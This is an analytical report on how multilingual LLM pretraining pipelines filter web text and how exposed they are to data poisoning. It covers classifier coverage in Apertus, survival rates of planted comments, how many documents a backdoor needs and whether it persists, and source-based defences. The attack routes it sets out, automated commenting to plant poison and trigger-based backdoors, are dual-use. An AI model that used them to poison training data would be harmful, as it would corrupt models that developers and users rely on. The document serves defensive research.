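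Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) made the widest attempt so far in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They took a random 0.1% of the data in FineWeb2's 100 largest languages, about 5 million documents, and used a language model to translate it into English. They scored the translations with two existing English classifiers, then trained a new classifier to predict those scores from embeddings of the original text, so that it could score new documents without translation. Their preferred encoder supports over 1,800 combinations of language and script.

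There is less evidence for smaller languages. For English and the 20 largest other languages, the team trained 1-billion-parameter models and compared benchmark scores. With the better of the team's two classifiers, the average score was 41.4%, compared with 38.5% without a quality classifier and 41.2% with the best earlier method. Larger models trained on all the available languages showed smaller gains over unfiltered text.

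Languages below the top 20 had too few benchmarks for this, so the team had a language model write encyclopedia articles and checked whether the classifier scored them above ordinary web pages. It did, even in Basque when its training data contained no Basque, though scores were lower in languages it had not trained on. Machine-written encyclopedia articles are easy to distinguish from ordinary web pages, and the test covered only eight languages, including English and French.

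For languages beyond the top 100, Sabolčec and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with those of three large language models. The correlation was positive in every language they show, apart from one model's scores for Asháninka, spoken in Peru, and another's for Hote, spoken in Papua New Guinea. No speakers of these languages checked the results. If the language models and the encoder both handle Hote poorly, agreement between them could reflect cues such as layout or borrowed words. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for researchers, with an item on whether people evaluated at least some of the data in each language.

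### Translating before checking for toxicity

One shortcut for detecting toxicity in other languages is to translate the text into English and use an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by a team mostly at Meta, tests this on ten datasets in 17 languages. Human annotators labelled all the datasets, so the results measure agreement with human judgement, which is better evidence than most quality filters have.

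The team measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In 13 of 16 languages, translating the text before classifying it beat the best available classifier that had not been trained on matching data. Some of the gains were large, such as from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.75 to 0.96 in Turkish. Translation did worse in Arabic (0.89 against 0.92) and Hindi (0.44 against 0.46), and tied in Hebrew at 0.44.

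Four of translation's 13 wins mean very little, because both methods scored below 0.5, or worse than chance, in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. Telugu had the best result of the four, rising from 0.43 to 0.49 with translation. In the other nine languages, translation won and scored better than chance. Of these nine, Thai has the fewest documents in FineWeb2, with 36 million.

Scores consistently below chance are odd, since random guessing should score near 0.5. The four languages and Hindi all come from one dataset of Indian-language comments. A mismatch between that dataset's labels and what the classifiers count as toxic could be part of the cause, so these scores may be weak evidence about the languages themselves. Amharic has the fewest FineWeb2 documents of the 17 languages, about 280,000, yet translation followed by an English classifier gave an unexpectedly high score of 0.99,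 well above the 0.88 of a classifier trained on matching Amharic data.

One test used the same classifiers with different translation systems. The benefit of translating text before classifying it grew with the amount of text in the language and the quality of the translations. Translation therefore tends to help least in the languages that most lack their own classifiers.

Language models trained to be safe sometimes refuse to translate the toxic text that the classifier is meant to detect. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language but improved detection in only 11 of 17, mainly the larger ones.

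Compute is less of an obstacle to translation for small languages than for large ones. Sabolčec and colleagues used about 750 GPU hours to translate their 5 million documents. At that rate, translating the 2.37 billion documents in the *DAiSy* experiment would take over 350,000 GPU hours, but translating all the Amharic in FineWeb2 would take about 42. For Amharic, translation quality is more likely to be the obstacle.

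### One classifier for 1,600 languages

OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier from *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), accepts text in 1,600 languages without translating it first. Like the quality filters, it uses an encoder to produce an embedding and a small network to turn that into a score. Its training and test sentences come from *MuTox* (2024), an earlier project on detecting toxicity in speech, and cover 30 languages. English and Spanish supply about 40% of the training data, and each of the other languages has between 887 and 1,476 training sentences.

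OmniTOX averaged an AUC of 0.86 across 30 languages when trained on all of them. A version trained only on English and Spanish averaged 0.82 on the same 30. The older MuTox classifier averaged 0.80, despite training on more languages than that version. People labeled the test sentences. The 0.82 average includes English and Spanish, and scores for individual languages ranged from 0.62 to 0.97. These individual scores are rough because most languages had only 137 to 245 test sentences.

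An AUC does not directly measure how much toxic text a filter will catch. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 documents are toxic and a developer removes the 500 with the highest toxicity scores. If the scores of toxic and harmless documents both follow bell curves of equal width, the results are roughly as follows.

| AUC | Where OmniTOX or its two-language version reached it | Toxic documents removed | Harmless documents removed |
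|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Worst language, trained on English and Spanish | 11 | 489 |
| 0.82 | Average, trained on English and Spanish | 35 | 465 |
| 0.86 | Average, trained on 30 languages | 44 | 456 |
| 0.97 | Best language, trained on English and Spanish | 85 | 415 |

At an AUC of 0.82, the filter misses 65 of the 100 toxic documents, and 93% of what it removes is harmless. Real scores won't follow the curves exactly, but a filter with a respectable AUC can still miss much of the toxic text when such text is rare.

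Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that performance is unvalidated for the other 1,570 or so languages. They also built a translation system on the same encoder and estimated, from Bible text, that it usually conveyed a sentence's core meaning in English for 416 of 1,560 languages. If the encoder captures too little of the remaining languages to support translation, it may also miss much of what makes a sentence abusive. Both the translation threshold and the link to toxicity are estimates, though, and a classifier may need less information than a translation system does.

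### What "weaker outside English" can mean

The common claim that filters are weaker outside English can refer to several different defects, not all of which let more bad text through.

Accuracy falls in many smaller languages. In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo's F1 score dropped from 0.87 in English to 0.75 in Urdu, while the score of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, dropped only from 0.86 to 0.81. Both models are now old. The size of the gap clearly depends on the model, and it also depends on the labels. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), which describes a system for rewriting toxic sentences politely, reports that the Hebrew test data mixed insults with political disapproval, which made the right answer unclear. In low- and medium-resource languages, the system often failed to recognise toxicity when a sentence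 had several toxic elements.

Poor calibration is a different fault, because a classifier can rank documents well and still give scores that are too low or too high for the cut-off, as the Nordic classifier did in French. A developer who notices the problem can fix it without retraining the classifier by choosing a cut-off for each language.

Some filters remove too much text. *Explain the Flag* (2026) tested two language models as hate speech detectors and found that both over-flagged harmless text in Greek compared with English and French. Quality filters may also remove local knowledge. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.3% on a benchmark of cultural knowledge when trained on text selected by Sabolčec and colleagues' English-only classifier, and 61.6% when trained on text selected by their multilingual one. The difference is small, but it suggests that the English-only classifier discards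 good text because it doesn't look like good English text. Such over-filtering serves speakers of other languages badly, but it doesn't make it easier for poisoned text to get through.

For most languages, nobody has measured how well these classifiers work. Where tests exist, they can make a classifier look better than it would on ordinary web text because they contain a larger share of toxic text. The dataset in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) is 51% toxic, far more than ordinary web text. If a hypothetical classifier caught 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 20% of harmless ones, about 81% of the comments it flagged in such a dataset would be toxic. On text that is 1% toxic, the figure would be about 4%.

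### Why the accuracy gap overstates the poison problem

Quality and toxicity classifiers, like the rest of the pipeline, do not test for poisoned data. A polite, well-written page that makes false claims about a company may score well on both in English. Making the classifiers as accurate in Swahili as in English would not help them detect such a page.

If a quality filter keeps only a fixed share of top-ranked documents, a less accurate classifier may remove more of these poisoned documents. Suppose the filter keeps the top 10%, and someone plants 1,000 well-written documents. If a good English classifier ranks half of them in the top 10%, 500 survive. In a small language whose classifier is so poor that its ranking is random, only about 100 survive, because the filter still discards 90% of all documents. Without a classifier, this step removes none of them.

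Whether well-written poison gets through depends less on the classifier's accuracy than on whether the pipeline runs a classifier on the language and how much text it keeps. At the 56% retention rate used for Arabic, even a random ranking would let through 560 of the 1,000. Developers of models in smaller languages have good reasons to keep that much, since they have little text to spare.

The accuracy gap does matter for poison that is itself abusive, such as text meant to teach a model to insult people. An English toxicity filter has a fair chance of catching it. If the planted text scores like other toxic text, the calculation above suggests a filter would remove about 85 of 100 planted documents in the best of the 30 test languages and 11 in the worst.

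## What published training pipelines apply to each language

Few developers publish which filters they ran on which languages. The fullest account is *Apertus*, from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. Its first models, released in September 2025, were trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. The team's classifiers covered few of these languages, but most of the text is in the languages they covered.

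### Which classifiers ran on which languages

Almost all of the non-English web text came from FineWeb2. The table groups FineWeb2's languages by the classifiers the *Apertus* team applied to them. The shares come from adding up the team's document counts.

| Languages | Share of FineWeb2 documents | Quality classifier | Toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Polish, Dutch | 53% | Yes | Yes |
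| Russian, Japanese, Indonesian, Turkish, Czech, Arabic, Persian, Hungarian, Swedish, Greek, Danish, Vietnamese | 34% | Yes | No |
| About 1,790 others | 13% | No | No |

The toxicity filter removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language it covered, regardless of what share was actually toxic.

English was the ninth language with a toxicity classifier, but the team exempted two English datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, because it considered the filtering for educational text selective enough already. FineWeb-Edu supplied nearly all the English web text in the first 5 trillion tokens of training, so hardly any English text in that stage had gone through a toxicity classifier either.

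Most of the text in the bottom row isn't in low-resource languages. Korean, Romanian and Ukrainian each have more documents in FineWeb2 than Danish or Vietnamese, which have a quality classifier. The 20 largest languages without a classifier account for about four fifths of the text in that row. Languages outside FineWeb2's 40 largest make up 2.4% of its documents.

The team said it stopped at 20 languages, and used the FineWeb2 data for the rest unchanged, because the volume of web text drops off quickly after the largest languages.

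A year later, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) extended quality filtering to many more languages, using a classifier to keep the best 10% of documents in each of the 100 largest. The remaining languages, more than 1,700, still contribute a random 10% of their documents. They hold less than 2.4% of FineWeb2's documents, and FineWeb2 now supplies at most a fifth of the text mixture, so FineWeb2 text that the classifier did not score is probably under half a percent of the new models' training text. The toxicity filters are unchanged from the first version.

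However, Xu and colleagues built the new models by continuing to train the 2025 models, so the new models started with anything the earlier ones had learned from unscored text.

### What the other languages still get

Text in a language with no quality classifier is still filtered. Pages in Yoruba or Lao, for example, had already gone through FineWeb2's language thresholds, deduplication and per-language rules before the *Apertus* team received them. Penedo and colleagues also had people check the effect of the filter for distinctive words in three smaller languages, and found that the share of text in the right language had risen by almost 30% in some cases.

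Models trained on FineWeb2 beat models trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, although datasets that experts had built by hand for a single language sometimes produced better models than FineWeb2 did.

*Apertus* adds two filters that apply to every language. One replaces email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. The other removes websites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, even from crawls made years earlier. This removed about 8% of English tokens and 4% of tokens in other languages. Neither filter does much to stop poisoned data, since someone who wants a model to train on a page has no reason to block the crawler.

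The smaller languages therefore lack any step that scores a document's content. The rules can identify a page as probably running text in Yoruba, but they can't separate useful pages from useless ones, or abusive pages from polite ones.

### How sampling changes exposure

For languages without a classifier, the team randomly sampled 33% of documents for the first three of five training stages and 10% for the last two. The quality filter had kept the same fractions of documents in the larger languages, so the sampling kept each language's share of the mixture roughly as it is on the web.

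Suppose that 300 of a language's 30,000 documents are poison. A random 10% sample will contain about 3,000 documents, of which about 30 are poison. The share stays at about 1% because random sampling removes good and bad text at the same rate. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poison documents mattered more than their share, so random sampling gives some unintended protection.

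How often a model reads planted text also depends on repetition:

expected readings = n × r × k

Here n is the number of planted documents in the corpus, r is the share of them that remains after filtering and sampling, and k is the number of times the model trains on each remaining document.

The published mixtures allow a rough estimate of this for the larger *Apertus* model. In the first stage it trained on 5 trillion of the 8.6 trillion tokens available, so it read the average document in that pool 0.58 times. Adding up all five stages, and assuming that the program drew on each dataset in proportion to its size, gives these averages:

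| Document in FineWeb2 | Average readings during training |
|---|---|
| Language with a quality classifier, top tenth by score | 2.4 |
| Same, between the top tenth and the top third | 1.3 |
| Same, below the top third | 0 |
| Language without a classifier, any document | 0.55 |

If 1,000 planted documents were written well enough that a classifier put half of them in the top tenth, the model would read them about 1,200 times in total in Russian, even if the other half all fell below the cut. In a language without a classifier, it would read the same 1,000 documents about 550 times. The quality filter therefore roughly doubles exposure to fluent, useful-looking text. It reduces exposure to clumsy or spammy text, because the classifier would discard most of it in Russian, while random sampling would keep its usual fraction in a language without a classifier.

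This result depends on the team's decision to leave small languages at their natural frequency. Languages outside the 40 largest made up about 0.9% of the training text, or some 140 billion tokens, if their documents are of average length. A developer who wants better performance in those languages may well repeat their text, and tripling the repetition triples the number of times the model trains on any poison in it.

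Repeating documents can also cancel out the effect of filtering. When Turki and colleagues kept only the best 10% of Arabic documents, they copied the text ten times to fill the training run. If 100 of 1,000 planted documents survived such a cut, ten copies of each would bring the total back to 1,000. Training ten times on one document may have less effect than training once on each of ten different documents, so the filter could still help. But a retention rate is a poor measure of exposure unless the developer also gives the number of repeats.

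### Developers who keep only English

Many developers avoid the problem by leaving out languages other than English. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open American model, describes a corpus called Dolma 3 whose web pages had to score at least 0.65 for English on a fastText classifier. The team took the rule from DCLM, an earlier English corpus. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which covers small models that run on phones, gives the same threshold.

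This kind of rule can discard most web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that the English filter for the first Dolma corpus, with a threshold of 0.5, removed 61.7% of pages. Penedo and colleagues found that about 60% of their documents scored below the 0.65 threshold, and they used those documents as the source data for FineWeb2. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports a higher share of English, 58% of documents, but the team measured it on text they had already processed.

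In Dolma 3, by contrast, the English filter removed only 2.4% of the original pool. It ran after rules on length, symbols and repetition had removed 79%, and it rejected about 12% of the documents that reached it. If the original pool had roughly the same mix of languages as FineWeb2's, the earlier rules must have removed nearly all the non-English text, which is plausible for rules designed around English. The *Olmo 3* team notes that the order of these filters does not affect what remains, and that running the slow language classifier last would save money.

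Either way, a planted page in Swahili is unlikely to enter such a corpus, though Blevins and Zettlemoyer did find stray non-English text in supposedly English datasets. Pages planted in low-resource languages are therefore a risk mainly for developers who train on many languages.

Training only on English still leaves a model exposed to poisoned English pages. The *Olmo 3* pipeline discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of web text within each topic and repeated the best of the remaining text up to seven times. A planted English page that scored well could therefore appear in training more times than any FineWeb2 page in the estimate above.

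### What other developers disclose

Before Apertus, the best-documented multilingual pipeline was probably the one behind BLOOM, an open model from 2022. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes how native speakers chose the filter cut-offs for web text in 13 languages, using a tool that showed what each setting would remove. Contributors also adapted a list of flagged words for each language to catch pornographic spam. The organisers asked them to let some spam through rather than remove good pages. The 13 languages included Basque and Urdu, neither of which had a classifier in the first Apertus models. Small languages can evidently have carefully tuned filters if people who speak them do the work, but this work covered far fewer languages than the 1,811 in Apertus.

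Teams that build models for a single language do something similar. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish models, describes a quality classifier trained on hand-labelled documents. The classifier assesses a document from statistics about its characters, words and sentences, so it would not detect a false statement in well-written Polish.

Some datasets leave the filtering decision to developers. In GlotCC, Kargaran and colleagues flagged adult websites but did not remove them, because the blocklist they used also contains some harmless sites. A developer who ignores the flags will train on all of the flagged pages.

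Other documentation gives more detail for English than for non-English text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sorts web pages into mathematics, code, science, other English text and non-English text. It describes quality classifiers for English web text, science and code, and its total of 19.5 trillion tokens after rule-based filtering excludes non-English text.

Less is public about most of the widely used multilingual models. The *Apertus* team wrote in 2025 that developers who release only a model's weights "often reveal very little" about their training data "beyond the token count". They cite Llama 3 and Gemma 3 among the open-weight models. The team develops a competing model, and its claim allows for exceptions. Lists of supported languages are easier to find. Sabolčec and colleagues note that Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, supports 119 languages and dialects. That is far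 fewer than Apertus aims to cover, but the number doesn't show which filters ran on each language.

Apertus's figures therefore can't be assumed to hold for Qwen, Gemma, EuroLLM or the frontier laboratories' closed models. Those developers may filter small languages more or less carefully than the Apertus team did, and may leave most of those languages out. Apertus looks vulnerable partly because its developers published enough for outsiders to find the gaps.

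### Scarce text and strict filters

A developer who wants to close the gap can filter small languages harder or exclude them, but both options have drawbacks for speakers of those languages. Of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb2, 642 have 100 documents or fewer. Keeping the best tenth would leave such a language with ten documents at most. Even Korean, with 58 million documents in FineWeb2, has little text compared with English. *KORMo* (2025), on an open Korean model, calls the strictness of filtering a particularly critical choice for this reason. But it also reports that removing redundant text helped the models more than having extra text did, so strict filtering does not always make a model worse.

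Excluding a language is the surest way to keep out poisoned text in that language, and the developer loses little by doing it. If everything outside the 40 largest languages is about 1% of the training text, dropping it would probably make little difference to an English-speaking user. The harm would fall almost entirely on speakers of the excluded languages, who would get a model trained on little or no text in those languages.

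Scarcity doesn't fully explain the choices in the first Apertus models, though. *Apertus* left small languages unfiltered because they have so little text, but then discarded between 67% and 90% of that text at random. With a working classifier, the team could have chosen which text to keep without discarding any more.

The better argument for random sampling is that nobody had a reliable classifier for most of those languages in 2025. A bad classifier makes the same mistake every time and might remove all the local news or all the poetry, whereas a random sample keeps some of each. Xu and colleagues switched to selection for 80 more languages once a classifier was available, which suggests that the lack of one had been a large part of the problem.

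Human review is an option between filtering a language with a classifier and excluding it. Most FineWeb2 corpora are small enough that a few speakers could read a sample in a day or two and check which websites it came from, which is not feasible for the 605 million documents in Russian. But it would be difficult to find and pay speakers of more than a thousand languages, and a sample could still miss a handful of planted pages.

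## Estimates of how much poison survives and how much is needed

Filters for English web text would remove most planted comments, but a few hundred surviving documents can be enough to teach a model a simple backdoor. Researchers have measured how much poison survives and how much is needed only in English and other large languages. Estimates for low-resource languages therefore rely partly on arithmetic, and the results don't always favour the attacker.

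### From a comment section to a corpus

Graf and colleagues applied HalfLife, their stage-by-stage calculation, to public comment sections, where strangers can add text to a page they don't own. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive.

The team then replaced the existing comments in the saved pages with short questions and answers, about 37 words on average. An extraction program kept the planted text in 71.9% of cases. Next came the filters for Dolma 3, the English corpus behind Olmo 3. Rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, the English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained:

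P(filters keep it) = 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

If someone commented on every page that allows it, about 0.13% of crawled pages (0.15% in the paper's introduction) would carry planted text into the corpus. This would take about 75 million comments in an archive of 2.2 billion pages. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so such a campaign would affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes.

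An attacker may need far less poison. Someone who picks crawled pages at random needs n / P(included) attempts to get n documents into the corpus, where P(included) is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For 250 documents, that is about 190,000 attempts, which the team considers feasible with automated commenting. Most attempts fail because the page has no comment section. A comment on a crawled page has roughly a 4% chance of getting into the corpus.

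The team simulated the attack and posted nothing on live websites, because that could have harmed users. They confirmed that automated posting works on private copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments. On real sites, moderators and spam filters would block some posts, so 3.4% is probably too high. The calculation also starts from pages that a crawler had already saved, so it doesn't account for the chance that no crawler visits after the comment appears. For these reasons, the 0.13% figure for Dolma 3 is more likely too high than too low.

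HalfLife can also show that a poisoning route fails. Graf and colleagues used it to test automated advertisements, another way to put outsiders' text on other people's pages. The advertisements' text never reached the extraction program because it appears only after a page's scripts run, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them.

### A check against a released dataset

Some evidence also comes from real planted text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the output of tools that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers useless or false text. The team found eight public addresses that Reddit users had described as serving such text. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents of this text from three of the addresses, all run by the tools' own developers.

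One of the three is a tarpit, a site that traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated pages. Two of the 2025 crawls behind FineWeb, a widely used English dataset, had captured 36 of the tarpit's pages. The team searched the 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of the 36. Their copy of the FineWeb pipeline had kept 3.0% of the archived tarpit pages, so they expected about one. A single page is weak evidence, but it suggests that a simulated pipeline can give a realistic estimate. Although the page was nonsense, FineWeb's language filter scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985.

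How much poison survived depended heavily on the pipeline. The table compares ordinary crawled pages with text from a service that deliberately inserts errors. Human reviewers found at least one error in 70% of the service's text documents they checked.

| Text | Kept by FineWeb filters | Kept by C4 filters | Kept by DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crawled pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
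| Text with deliberate errors | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |

All three pipelines are for English, but only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English, which helps explain why the faulty text often did better. The difference between pipelines matters more here, because Graf and colleagues measured 5.5% for Dolma 3, and another developer's filters could keep many times more or almost nothing.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested three published sets of poison that other researchers had used to change models' behaviour. They ran each poisoned document and its clean original through the same English filters, which did not detect this poison either. The survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and some poisoned versions survived more often than the originals.

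### What changes with more languages

Nobody has run HalfLife on a multilingual pipeline, where two of the stages would clearly be different. The English filter removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, and a multilingual pipeline would sort many of those under other languages instead of discarding them. It might also have no quality filter, as was the case for most of the languages in the first Apertus models.

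Suppose a crawl contains 10,000 pages in some small language, and the rates for comment sections and extraction are the same as in Graf and colleagues' sample. Even if an attacker commented on every page that allowed it, only about 244 pages with planted text would reach the filters. The table gives hypothetical estimates of how many of those pages would end up in the corpus under different assumptions.

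| What happens after extraction | Share of the 244 pages kept | Poisoned pages in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All three filters, at the rates measured for Dolma 3 | 5.5% | 13 |
| No quality filter | 11.6% | 28 |
| No quality filter, and every page passes the language filter | 28.8% | 70 |
| As above, then a random third of documents | 9.6% | 23 |
| As above, then a random tenth of documents | 2.9% | 7 |

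With no quality filter and a language filter that removed nothing, about five times as much poison would get through. Random sampling like the Apertus team's would then reverse most of that increase, or bring the amount below its starting level. Language filters for small languages are also not necessarily lenient. FineWeb2's Swahili threshold removed a slightly larger share of text than the English filter did here, though a fluent Swahili page would presumably be more likely than average to pass.

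The number of pages is the tighter limit. With no quality filter and no losses to the language filter, a language would need about 36,000 crawled pages for comment sections alone to supply 250 poisoned documents. Most languages in FineWeb2 have far fewer documents than that after filtering. By this estimate, the languages most exposed to planted comments are mid-sized ones with enough pages and no quality classifier, rather than the very smallest.

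The assumptions could easily be wrong. The 3.4% comes from a crawl mostly of pages in major languages, and comment sections may be much rarer or much more common on Lao or Quechua sites. A corpus that pools many crawls contains more pages than a single crawl. An attacker who publishes whole pages doesn't depend on comment sections.

Graf and colleagues argue that the web text of a lower-resource language may be easier to saturate with poison, and that this makes such attacks particularly concerning for groups training non-English models. They did not measure this. The argument seems strongest for planted claims that compete with true ones. If a language has only five pages about a company, ten false pages outnumber them, whereas in English there would be thousands of other pages. The argument is weaker for a backdoor with a rare trigger, because ordinary text never contains the trigger and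 so can't contradict the poison.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, so the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

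The team counted a backdoor as working if adding the trigger raised the *perplexity* of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

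The result also held in fine-tuning. When the team taught a chatbot to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how much poison they needed.

If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is nearly constant, models trained on many languages lose a strong protection. If the attacker instead had to control 0.1% of the training text, replacing every document in a small language would not be enough. FineWeb2 has about 4.6 billion documents, so a language with 30,000 of them accounts for less than 0.001%, which is less than a hundredth of the poison required. A developer could then reasonably decide that such languages were too small to worry about.

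If 250 documents are enough whatever the size of the corpus, that reasoning fails. An attacker would need to poison less than 1% of the language's documents, and the billions of clean documents in other languages would give little protection. Only languages with a few hundred documents or fewer would be too small to hold enough poison.

But Souly and colleagues did not test any low-resource language. Their gibberish backdoor requires hardly any knowledge of a language, and their other pretraining backdoor switched the model from English to German, a language it would have read plenty of. A model might need more than 250 examples to learn something from text in a language it barely understands, or fewer if it has read little else in that language. Both guesses are reasonable, and the experiments provide no evidence for one over the other.

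### How much of the effect lasts

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had run such a test a year earlier with four kinds of English-language poison. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, and then gave the models standard chatbot training on clean data.

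A gibberish backdoor survived almost completely, working on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. It still clearly persisted when the team reduced the poison to 0.001% of the data, or 1 million tokens. That is not far above the roughly 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so the two experiments give roughly similar estimates of how much text this particular backdoor needs.

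The one attack that failed was meant to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. It failed because the models never learned the behaviour, not because of safety training. Even before that training, they could not answer such requests coherently. The team suggests that this kind of backdoor needs more examples. If so, poison in a language that a model handles badly may also need more examples.

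Hu and colleagues give another reason not to treat 250 documents as a universal threshold. They planted 2,500 poisoned documents to make a 4-billion-parameter software agent run a harmful command. After training on clean data, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of test prompts, a result from a single training run. With 200 times as much poison, the comparable figure was 20%.

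In their experiment with planted company preferences, Graf and colleagues measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points higher this rate was for a model trained on data with 0.1% poison tokens than for a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Rise before instruction tuning | Rise after instruction tuning |
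|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Every model picked up the preference about equally well. The larger models then lost more of it, which would be reassuring if the trend continued. But Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted the same kind of preference in models of up to 7 billion parameters and still found a consistent bias after chatbot training. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, and neither isolated the cause.

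Graf and colleagues' results at the lowest dose, measured before instruction tuning, fit the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data. With 0.001% poison, the rise was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest, which was trained on 20 times as much text and therefore 20 times as much poison.

### The poison planted in Apertus

Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs to see which ones work and which persist. The Apertus team did this, and its report, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes two sets of documents that the team added to the pretraining data.

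One set contains false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact. The documents are fan websites, conversations with an assistant, or dense paragraphs that repeat the claim in different words. The rest of the corpus contains correct information about the same creatures, which competes with the false claims. The other set teaches a backdoor that makes the model answer English questions in German when a trigger appears. It consists of 50 conversations, each included twice.

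The team kept the numbers low and the behaviours harmless so that any damage would be small and easy to undo. It planted nothing in the later training stages, so researchers can test whether the behaviours survive normal fine-tuning. The appendix that describes the poison gives no results. Judging by Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 exposures would probably be too few for a backdoor, but those experiments tested a different behaviour in models smaller than the largest Apertus model.

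Both the models and the planted documents are public, so outsiders can run the test. But the backdoor uses English and German, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about low-resource languages. Because Apertus covers so many languages, it would have been a good model for planting the same harmless facts in languages with very different amounts of training data and measuring how many documents each language required.

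### Defences based on where text comes from

Several proposed defences rely on a text's source or when it appeared, and most of these work much the same way in any language. Graf and colleagues propose three of them for developers.

A developer could treat comments separately from the main text of a page. The simplest way is to locate them using the page's code and remove them before filtering, which requires no knowledge of the language. A less drastic option is to run separate quality checks on the comments, but a check that scores their content would need a classifier for each language. The drawback of removing comments is that, for small languages, they may be one of the few sources of everyday writing in a corpus otherwise full of scripture and encyclopedia articles.

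Source-based filtering would flag or reduce the weight of pages where anyone can post without logging in. A program can identify these pages from their code and address alone. Hu and colleagues similarly mention preferring trusted sources to anonymous web text. But Bible and Wikipedia sites already dominate most of FineWeb2's corpora, and a strict list of trusted sources would increase their share. Attackers can also edit Wikipedia, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues cite an estimate that such edits could affect 0.27% of the whole pretraining dataset for OLMo, an earlier English model.

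Comparing crawls over time would identify pages that had gained comments since the last visit. This too needs no classifier, only the older copies, which Common Crawl keeps. But comment sections routinely get new comments, so the method would flag a great many harmless pages. It might work better at the level of a whole language. If a language normally gains a few dozen pages per crawl, a sudden jump would be easy to notice, and a person could then check where the new pages came from.

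Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend watching public forums where people disclose sites that serve poison, since such disclosures led them to all three sites that Common Crawl had captured. A blocklist of disclosed sites works in any language, but a serious attacker presumably would not disclose theirs. For text from undisclosed sources, they recommend checking its factual claims, which is much harder in a language with few reference works and tools.

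Website owners can help by requiring logins, limiting how fast people can post, and using moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. Many comment sections run on WordPress, so safer default settings there would protect sites in small languages whose owners never think about the problem.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and similar poison, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived. Rewriting text in a small language would also require a model that writes that language well.

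Hu and colleagues doubt that developers can guarantee clean data and think it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. A safeguard that blocks a dangerous command works the same way whatever language the poison was in, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from repeating a planted falsehood. None of these teams measured how much poison the source-based defences would remove, or how much good text in a small language they would remove with it.

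## A translation experiment that tested both filters and transfer

In 2024, Wang and colleagues, who proposed the "springboard" idea, tested both filters and transfer on one translation system. Most of their poisoned data in a smaller language pair passed two standard filters, and the backdoor then altered some translations between two other languages. The effect on English output was modest and varied a lot with the words involved.

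### Poison in one pair, tests in another

The team trained the model on 98.78 million sentences paired with their translations, covering 30 translation directions among English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. They planted 1,024 poisoned pairs in the Malay–Javanese data, which has about 430,000 pairs, and looked for effects in Indonesian–English, which has 54 million. The poisoned pairs made up about 0.001% of the whole corpus but 0.24% of the Malay–Javanese part.

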